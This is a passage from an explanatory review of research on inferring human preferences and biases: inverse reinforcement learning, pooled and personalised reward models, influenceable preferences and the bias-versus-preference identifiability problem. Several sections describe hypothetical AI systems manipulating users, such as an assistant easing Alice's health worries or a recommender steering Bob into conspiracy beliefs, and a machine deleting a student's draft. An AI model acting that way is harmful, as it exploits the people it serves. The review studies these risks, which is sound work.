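| The customer has no settled taste and works one out while choosing | The order depends on how the app presents the dishes | Context-dependent reward: R(dish, context) |

With names, an observer could identify the flatmates, and dates would help distinguish a switch from a slow change. To detect the last case, the observer also needs to know what was on the screen.

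### Sorting people into groups

People in the same situation often want different things. Some of the smokers in the Philippine bank study staked money on quitting, for example, but most did not. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, extended IRL to unlabelled recordings that reflect several reward functions. Their method, expectation-maximisation, works like this:

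1. Guess a reward function R_k for each group, and each group's share ρ_k of the recordings.
2. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it came from group k, which is proportional to ρ_k × P(trajectory | R_k).
3. Fit each R_k again, giving each trajectory a weight equal to that probability.
4. Repeat until the groups stop changing.

If curry lovers order curry 88 per cent of the time, noodle lovers order it 12 per cent of the time, and the groups are equally large, a customer who orders curry once is 88 per cent likely to be a curry lover. A customer who orders it three times in a row is 99.7 per cent likely to be one. But if every order comes from a new customer, the orders from two opposed groups look the same as those from one group of indifferent people. The method therefore needs several choices from each person. Babeş-Vroman's team used the method to learn a human driver's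 preferences in a simple motorway simulator.

The analyst has to choose the number of groups in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed this requirement with a prior that allows new groups to form as needed to fit the data, and reported better results than earlier methods. Researchers have since used expectation-maximisation to sort students by how they study. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that this work described each situation with only 17 discrete features, and that such methods don't extend to large, continuous sets of situations.

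*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) points out that the same mathematics applies whether the groups of recordings come from different people or from one expert doing different tasks.

### Goals that switch

A method that gives each trajectory a single reward function will miss a change of mind partway through. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) gives the example of a driver who is taking the motorway to lunch and changes route when a toll comes into effect. The paper assigns each intention its own reward function. But if the driver has always disliked paying, their preferences may not have changed, since a single reward function that includes the toll would explain both routes. Whether a reward has changed therefore depends partly on what the observer counts as part of the situation.

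Separate evidence supports sudden switches. In 2022 Zoe Ashwood and colleagues reported that mice alternate between discrete strategies when judging what they perceive, and the goal-switching model M2 shows that people expect such switches in others. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as having a small set of reward functions and a hidden state that selects among them. Its next goal depends only on its current one. But thirst and frustration build up over time, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), which introduced a method called SWIRL, also accounts for the animal's history.

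### Goals that drift

Thirst, hunger and tiredness can also change an animal's goals gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model the reward for being at place s at time t as

R_t(s) = Σ α_k(t) · u_k(s).

Each u_k is a "goal map", which gives every place a fixed reward, and the weight α_k(t) sets how much that map matters at time t. A prior keeps the weights from changing quickly. For 127 places and a 20-second trip, two goal maps and their weights need 294 numbers, while separate rewards for every place and second would need 2,540. The algorithm alternately adjusts the maps and the weights to make the recorded moves more probable under the noisy choice rule.

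The team applied this to recordings of mice that had spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one end point. From 200 of their trips, the algorithm recovered one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at the entrance, which led home. The water had the higher reward for about the first six seconds, and then home did. For ten other mice, which were not thirsty and had no water in the maze, the algorithm found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places inside. In both groups, the method was much better than IRL with a fixed reward at predicting trips that were not in the training data.

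This is good evidence that the mice did not pursue one fixed set of places throughout a trip. It is weaker evidence of gradual change, because the method fits one set of weights to all the trips. If every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, some after four seconds and others after eight, the fitted weights would still change smoothly. The water port also gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had little reason to stay, even if it was as thirsty as before.

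Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead modelled the thirsty mice as switching suddenly between reward functions. Their model, PRISM, uses a small neural network with a memory to select which one applies at each step. They first tested it on a simulated agent whose chance of giving up rises with each barrier it meets, from 15 per cent after one to 45 per cent after three. PRISM recovered the agent's rewards better than a model in which the next goal depends only on the present one.

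On the mouse data it found three goals, which the team named water, home and explore. Its average score for predicting moves in unseen trips was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. A score of 0 would mean predicting every move with certainty. The network sees each move before assigning it a goal, which may have helped its score. The comparison also covered only SWIRL and fixed-reward methods, so it does not show that switching explains the mice's behavior better than drift.

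Allowing rewards to change makes IRL more ambiguous, since the ambiguity can now arise at every time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this problem and limits this ambiguity by preferring explanations with few switches. Behaviour can also change while the reward stays the same, because the person or animal is still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate problem and estimates a learner's reward from recordings made at different stages. Ashwood's team found that selecting similar trips excluded roughly the first 25 for each mouse, when the animals were learning the maze.

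### Preferences built while choosing

All these methods assume that a person has a preference before anyone asks about it. A 1971 experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic is hard to reconcile with this. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each bet separately. Slovic and others later argued that people often construct a preference when they need one, and that the question affects what they pay attention to. For example, a question about price draws attention to the prize money.

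A context-dependent reward function can represent this by letting the weights depend on the question. Suppose bet A offers a 90 per cent chance of $10, bet B offers a 20 per cent chance of $40, and a person scores each bet by adding points for the chance and the prize. When choosing between the bets, they give 5 points for a certain win, proportionally fewer for lower chances, and 1 point for every $10. Bet A scores 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 and bet B scores 1 + 4 = 5, so they choose A. If a certain win is worth only 2 points when they set prices, A scores 2.8 and B scores 4.4, so they put a higher price on B.

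An observer who sees only this person's choices and another who sees only the prices they give will reach opposite conclusions about what they prefer, and more data of either kind won't make the observers agree. Recording which question the person was asked makes their answers easier to predict, but we still wouldn't know which answer an assistant should act on.

Some preferences are more stable than this. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to consider buying goods at a price taken from their social security numbers. Students with higher numbers then offered more for the goods, but they still offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one. A person may therefore have a stable ranking of some things without a stable price for them. Later replications found that the arbitrary number had a much weaker effect.

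### One reward for two groups

AI developers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function to all of them. To see what this does, suppose a canteen asks its customers to compare a hot curry, a soup and a slice of toast. Everyone values the soup at 1 and the toast at −1. Half the customers love chilli and value the curry at 3, and the other half hate it and value the curry at −3. They all follow the noisy choice rule with β = 1. The last column gives the predictions of the Bradley-Terry model that best fits the pooled answers:

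| Comparison | Chilli lovers | Chilli haters | Everyone | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry over soup | 88% | 2% | 45% | 35% |
| Curry over toast | 98% | 12% | 55% | 65% |
| Soup over toast | 88% | 88% | 88% | 78% |

The fitted rewards are 0.63 for soup, 0 for curry and −0.63 for toast. Someone with these rewards would mildly prefer soup and find curry acceptable. No customer at the canteen has these preferences, because half would rank curry first and half last.

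Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the love of chilli a "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that in such cases, given unlimited comparisons between random pairs, the fitted reward function ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Here the soup wins 72 per cent of its comparisons, the curry 50 and the toast 28.

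The Borda count takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise school students on paying for college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the low-income students, who make up a fifth of the total, and −1 to each of the others. Its average value is then 1.2 per student, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also note that giving more weight to strong feelings can let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

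The rule can also overturn a majority and reward dishonesty. Suppose 60 per cent of customers rank curry above noodles and noodles above soup, while 40 per cent rank noodles above soup and soup above curry. Curry beats noodles by 60 to 40, but noodles have the higher Borda count, 70 per cent to 60, because every customer ranks them above soup. If the customers who favour curry falsely claim to prefer soup to noodles, the count for noodles drops to 40 per cent and curry wins with 60.

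### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that option a beats option b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the canteen, a single score cannot explain why the curry nearly ties with both the soup and the toast when the soup easily beats the toast. A wide spread for the curry can. With means of 1, 0 and −1 for soup, curry and toast, a standard deviation of 1.2 for soup and toast and about 7.8 for curry reproduces all three pooled percentages. The figure for curry overstates the disagreement, because one bell curve is a poor description of two separate groups, but it correctly identifies the dish that divides people.

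Siththaranjan's team tested the method on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the reward model's input did not include which instruction each rater had followed. The team then measured how often each reward model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was a "jailbreak", written to get a chatbot to misbehave. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of comparison did so 25 per cent of the time. The team also trained a distributional model, which spread probability over a fixed list of scores, and ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their scores, close to the worst plausible score. This model ranked the harmful answer higher 13 per cent of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 for the ordinary model.

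The improvement came from being cautious about answers whose scores had a wide spread. When the team used the average score instead, the same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32 per cent. The method also does not show why raters disagree. In this test they had different instructions, but different tastes or carelessness could also widen the spread.

### A reward for each person

The canteen could serve everyone better if it knew who liked chilli. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that infers such preferences from a few of each person's comparisons. One part of the model, the encoder, turns these comparisons into a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes. Another part gives each option a reward r(option, z). The model doesn't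 need data on what the groups are or which one a person belongs to.

In the canteen, one question can be enough to predict a customer's other choices. A customer who picks the curry over the soup is 98 per cent likely to be a chilli lover, so the canteen can be 96 per cent confident that they would also pick the curry over toast. Asking them to compare soup with toast would not reveal which group they belong to, because both groups answer alike. Poddar's team had the model choose informative questions like the first one, and in simulated tasks it needed only half as many questions to reach the same performance.

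The team also compared the accuracy of three reward models based on the small language model GPT-2:

| Simulated users | Bradley-Terry | Distributional | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who disagree about pets (disputed pairs only) | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two who value helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Four who each value a different quality | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The other two methods scored low partly because the team removed comparisons on which all the users agreed. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't do well on the comparisons that remain. The test shows that a handful of answers can be enough to identify which kind of user is responding. But the users were simulated and each followed one simple rule, whereas real people rarely fall into two or four neat types.

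By 2026 harder tests had given less encouraging results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers in which one met a particular user's stated needs and the other avoided them. Poddar's method picked the right answer 58 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. SynthesizeMe, a 2025 method that writes a description of the user from past choices, scored 58 to 62 per cent. Both were at a disadvantage because the benchmark has only one question per user and Ma's team had to adapt the methods. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 75.94 per cent, without seeing the user's profile in the main test. It did well partly because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. Human raters also judged the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general.

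Many personalised reward models receive the user's past comparisons as part of their input. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels in these comparisons, so that each described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 86 per cent of previously correct predictions stayed the same. Including the past comparisons had greatly improved accuracy in training, so the models did use them, but seem to have relied on clues such as the topics a user asked about. Wang's team instead used each comparison to adjust some of the model's weights, in opposite directions for the preferred and rejected answers. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

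The right answer is also hard to establish. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and human ratings of personalised answers. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper suggests that, ideally, the user should judge, but the user's judgement may depend on when and how they are asked.

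### Which version of the person?

A system that knows someone's present tastes perfectly may still change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant could itself have caused this change, for example by easing her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy.

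To study such cases, Carroll's team extended the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function is part of what the system's actions can change. They compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | Reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
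| The person at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | The system may manipulate them freely if they approve afterwards |
| The person at the start | The system should gain nothing from changing their wants | It holds them to old wishes, and may make their later self miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | People grow and change on their own | It gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still influence them badly |
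| The person at each moment, but the system may not affect how their wants change | It rules out influence | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for later steps | The system cannot plan a slow manipulation | Some manipulation, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| One version that the designer considers the right one | It works if the choice is good | Somebody has to make that choice |
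| Every version the person could become | The system acts only if none of them would be worse off than if it did nothing | Often the only such option is to do nothing |

The first answer is close to what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100, and showing him each later one scores 100. The total score is positive after the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will lead him to believe them.

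Following a person's initial preferences would protect Bob but not Derek, whose case is adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

Part of Bob's case may be easier than it looks. Carroll and colleagues allow for changes in beliefs as well as wants. If Bob wants the truth both before and after his conversion, the system has given him false beliefs, which is a good reason to side with the earlier Bob. This does not help with Derek, who may understand a poet's life well both before and after he changes his mind.

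The formal model cannot settle such cases on its own. Suppose the system plays Bob difficult music that he dislikes at first and later loves. The rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy theory example, yet many people would welcome this influence. Carroll's team assumed that the rewards of every version of a person were known, so better reward inference would not remove the problem.

One proposal is to let people express preferences about how their own wants change, which the model does not directly allow. Derek could then ask the assistant to encourage him to write, but to stop if he came to hate writing. Such a request is most useful before the influence begins, since Bob, once converted, might ask for more conspiracy theories.

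## Whether bias and preference can be told apart

The models so far each assume one particular way in which people fall short of the best choice, such as temptation, a false belief or a poor memory. An observer usually doesn't know which one applies. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer who assumes nothing can't work out both what someone wants and where they go wrong, however long the record of that person's behaviour.

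### Three players who play alike

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes every bias, habit and limit. The resulting policy is π = p(R). They assume the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The remaining task is to split π into p and R.

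Take a poker player, Alice, who can call or fold. Calling wins 10 with a strong hand and loses 10 with a weak one, and folding wins and loses nothing. Alice always calls with a strong hand and folds with a weak one. At least three descriptions of her fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Strong hand | Weak hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | Wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| Always takes the worst action | Wants to lose money | Call | Fold |
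| Calls with strong hands and folds with weak ones out of habit | Wants nothing | Call | Fold |

Watching more hands won't tell the three players apart, because they play every hand identically. But a coach who wanted to help should encourage the rational player, persuade the perverse one to do the opposite of what she does now, and leave the habitual one alone.

The habitual player shows that behaviour does not restrict R. Her planner ignores R, so she would play the same way even if R rewarded losing or something unrelated to the game.

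This problem is worse than the ambiguity under perfect rationality. An observer can reduce that ambiguity by watching people in new environments, but the perverse player with the reversed reward function acts the same as the rational one in every environment.

A machine that acts for Alice can't protect her by being careful either. Suppose it plays one strong hand on her behalf, not knowing whether she wants to win or lose. Whether it calls or folds, it may leave her 10 worse off than she could have been. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 5, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

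### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. They argue as follows:

1. Running any fitting planner on its reward function produces Alice's play, so a program that describes the two already contains her play.
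2. A few more lines turn that program into a description of the habitual player. They store the play as a fixed habit and set every reward to zero.
3. The habitual player is therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation. If the shortest fitting program has 1,000 characters and the extra lines take 50, she needs at most 1,050.
4. Two minus signs turn any planner and reward function into their opposites. The reverse of the true explanation is therefore about as simple as the true one.
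5. The true explanation is probably a good deal longer than the shortest, because it has to describe how Alice really thinks.

The same method gives another simple explanation, in which Alice gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. This explanation treats her apparent lapses as things she wanted to do, so she never makes a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the fifth step, a conjecture, with examples. A full description of the buyers in the social security number experiment would have to state how strongly the arbitrary number affects each kind of product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The true explanation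 therefore probably contains information that isn't in the behaviour. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true explanation were the shortest of all, its reverse would be nearly as short, so simplicity would give little reason to choose helping Alice over harming her.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A specially designed language wouldn't help much in practice, because its designer would already have to know the true explanation. Simplicity is still not enough to tell bias from preference if it takes into account a program's running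 time as well as its length.

### What an observer could add

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to these judgments too, so people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and advise finding the smallest set that works.

Psychology is an obvious source of assumptions for separating bias from preference. Assuming that people usually act sensibly given their goals excludes the perverse player, and findings about memory or discounting restrict the planner further. But psychologists identified those biases by assuming something about what their subjects wanted, such as more money rather than less. One could instead treat biases as the best use of limited thinking in the conditions under which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think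 this would be extremely difficult, and they reject the assumption it requires, that human goals roughly amount to reproductive success.

Researchers can also start with tasks whose rewards they know, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. If we are sure that Alice wants to win a tournament, we can infer her planner from her play and use it to work out what she wants elsewhere. This requires her to plan in the same way in both places. It also requires us to be right that she wants to win, which is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

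Other evidence may come from inside the person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a full house, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards her opponent Bob could hold would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he would. If we could read her mind like a computer program, we could see whether it called when the estimated chance of winning was above a half or below it. We would also have to know that a particular pattern in her brain stood for "chance of winning", which is itself a hard problem.

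Experimenters can also change people's environment and observe how they respond, which Rawat and Rust note may help to identify what observation alone leaves open. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users with confirmation bias, who give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. It shows that biased and unbiased users can be impossible to tell apart by their actions, but that a period in which actions earn no reward can distinguish them. The method works for biases that depend on the user's beliefs but can fail for static ones, and it was tested in simulations.

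Sometimes bias and preference don't need to be told apart. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result that certain predictions about new situations are the same for every combination of rewards, beliefs and discount factor that fits the data. The coach does need to tell them apart in Alice's case, because the right advice depends on which player she is.

### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who mistakes this for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the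 draft so that the student could write it again.

Their planner is a neural network that takes in a map and the reward on each square, and gives the probability of each action on each square. Inside, it carries out ten rounds of a calculation like the Bellman equation, updating the value of each square from the squares around it. Adjustable weights determine exactly how. The network is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted actions. The team could therefore use it in two directions:

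- With the rewards fixed, adjust the weights until the predictions match the person's actions. This learns the planner.
- With the weights fixed, adjust the rewards until the predictions match. This learns what the person wants.

Both of the team's methods assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone does not rule out the perverse player, so each method adds another. The first assumes that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks. The team trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to model how the person plans, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. The team trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network's weights and the inferred rewards together to fit the behavior in 8,000 grids with unknown rewards.

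The people were simulated, with six ways of planning, each with and without noisy choices. Overconfident people thought the likeliest result of an action was even likelier than it was, and underconfident people thought the reverse. Short-sighted people planned only a few steps ahead. For comparison, the team used the same network with a fixed planner that was either perfect or noisily rational. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage:

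| Simulated person | Assumed perfect | Assumed noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumed near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
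| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy sophisticated discounter | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Noisy and short-sighted | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy and underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner worked best on average, but much of its advantage came from learning whether the person was noisy. In most rows, the better of the two fixed planners was about as good as the learned ones. The clear exceptions were the noisy discounters, for whom learning from known rewards gained more than 20 points.

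The network itself also lowered the scores. When the team replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed nearly perfect choices, the score for perfect planners rose to 98.1. It was 96.1 for naive discounters and 96.7 for sophisticated ones, even though the assumption was wrong for both. For people whose only bias was noise, it fell to 8.7. In these grids, an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption did better than a flexible but imprecise one, as long as people made few random errors. Shah and colleagues expected learned planners to become more useful as the networks improved.

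Without the initial training on a perfect planner, the network learned weights and rewards together from scratch, which is the situation in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It predicted people's moves in new grids more accurately, getting 72 per cent right for perfect planners, compared with 64 per cent with the initial training. But planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the reward available.

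### Good predictions and wrong values

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this combination. They imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work will predict 99 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal but misjudges the person's plan on two days will predict only 98, and so seem to have the worse theory. Choosing the human model that predicts best would then lead to the wrong values, and the risk grows with the length of the plan.

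One reply is that people work towards goals in recognisable ways, so an observer who understands the goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but note that linguists expected computer models that represented grammatical structure to predict text best, and simpler models that ignored it did better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the few predictions that depend most on the person's values, such as what happens on day 100, and giving those more weight.

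They also simulated a procrastinator who puts off a tedious task until the last of nine days. After six days, an observer who assumes that people choose rationally apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it on the ninth day, the estimate returns roughly to where it started, because this observer can explain the delay followed by the work only as noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting avoids this mistake, as in the example of the promised comments on a friend's draft.

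A model of a person can also be wrong about what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may not show what the pilot values. Software that labels actions in a video has to either treat the blow as a choice or ignore it, and both options assume an answer to that question. A model may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them. Records of online behaviour also leave out much of what people are working towards. They may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam the student was preparing for.

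### When a bias reveals more than perfect rationality

A person's bias can make their reward function easier to infer if the observer knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with many biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, they lowered the discount factor to make people short-sighted, and raised the probability of good outcomes to make them optimistic. They then measured how much probability an observer gave to the true reward function after watching each person. In small random environments, every bias except one that made people weigh losses and gains unequally had some strength at which an observer who knew the bias learned more than from a perfectly rational person.

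Perfect planners with different preferences often do the same thing. In one grid, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice and a small one, worth either 0 or 1, is close by. A perfect planner walks around the hole to the large reward in either case, so we can't infer the small reward's value from its path. A planner that looks only five steps ahead takes the small reward if it is worth 1 and leaves it if it is worth 0.

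Random errors can be informative too. A perfect planner always chooses the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. Under the noisy choice rule with β = 1, a person chooses it 73 per cent of the time in the one case and 95 per cent in the other, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues measure this with the mutual information between reward and behaviour,

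I(R; behaviour) = H(R) − H(R | behaviour),

where H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function beforehand and H(R | behaviour) is what remains afterwards. They prove that there are environments in which a perfect planner's behaviour reveals nothing and a noisy person's full pattern of choices reveals everything.

The same happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Watching them provided 0.70 units of information, about enough to narrow the four reward functions to two. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged under all four reward functions, and watching them provided 0.004 units.

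These gains disappear if the observer is wrong about the bias. When Chan and colleagues used the noisy choice rule for people with other biases, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had not watched at all. In the grid, an observer who sees a short-sighted person take the nearby reward will conclude that it is nearly as good as the distant one, even though the person never considered the distant one. Some of the error may come from fixing β at 10, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

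An approximately correct model of the bias was often enough. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one who used the noisy choice rule. So did an observer who assumed that a short-sighted person discounted the future heavily, when the person actually planned only a few steps ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This evidence all comes from simulated people with one bias each, whereas real people have several at once.

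### Which mistakes an observer can afford

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate, given unlimited data. They cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between recorded human behaviour and behaviour simulated with those models.

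| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policy correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None (the ranking is uncertain even without an error) |
| Noisy choice rule | Any pattern of mistakes, if the person chooses the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Hard to describe in simple terms | A wrong weight on entropy |

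This is a good argument for the noisy choice rule over perfect planning. An observer who uses the rule will find the best policy even if the person's mistakes follow a completely different pattern. But suppose someone chooses curry most often, then pizza, then noodles, although they like noodles better than pizza. The observer will correctly send them to the curry house, but when it is closed, will send them for pizza instead of noodles. For the shopper who usually takes the cereal at eye level, the observer will get even the top choice wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about maximum causal entropy.

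None of the three models can guarantee the right answer if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong idea of how actions change the world. In the bench example from the first section, if we multiply the gain of 4.5 for stepping onto the bench and the loss of 5 for stepping off by 10,000, they still cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.901, however, each visit to the bench gives the walker a net loss of 50, which is more than any meal is worth. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor can therefore make rewards that had no effect on the person's behavior outweigh everything else the person cares about.

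Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that such errors can be large however small the mistake in the discount factor is. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies the same way. They also showed that two people can behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. For example, at β = 2, someone who prefers curry to noodles by 0.01 chooses curry 50.5 per cent of the time, while someone who prefers noodles by the same amount chooses curry 49.5 per cent of the time.

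These proofs show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. A person who is almost indifferent between curry and noodles is barely worse off if a machine gets the preference backwards, but the distance measure ignores the strength of preferences and counts this as a complete failure. The bench example requires a walker whose feelings about benches are extremely strong and exactly balanced. An observer who assumes that only restaurants matter avoids that error, but not the milder one in the original walk, where the estimated tastes also depended on the discount factor. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may help, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

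### Does a better model give a better answer?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin with a worst case. When actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a brake pedal, then for any recording there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of only the exact actions in the recording. The change is tiny overall, but it affects all the observer's evidence. They think real biases are unlikely to fall so precisely on the recorded actions.

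They then prove that the error has a limit under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. In that case,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D(person ‖ model),

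where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the choices depend on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so improving the human model should pay off steadily. The condition often seems natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

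In the simulations, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. This held for simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted, and for simulated Lunar Lander players who misjudged the engine or were still learning.

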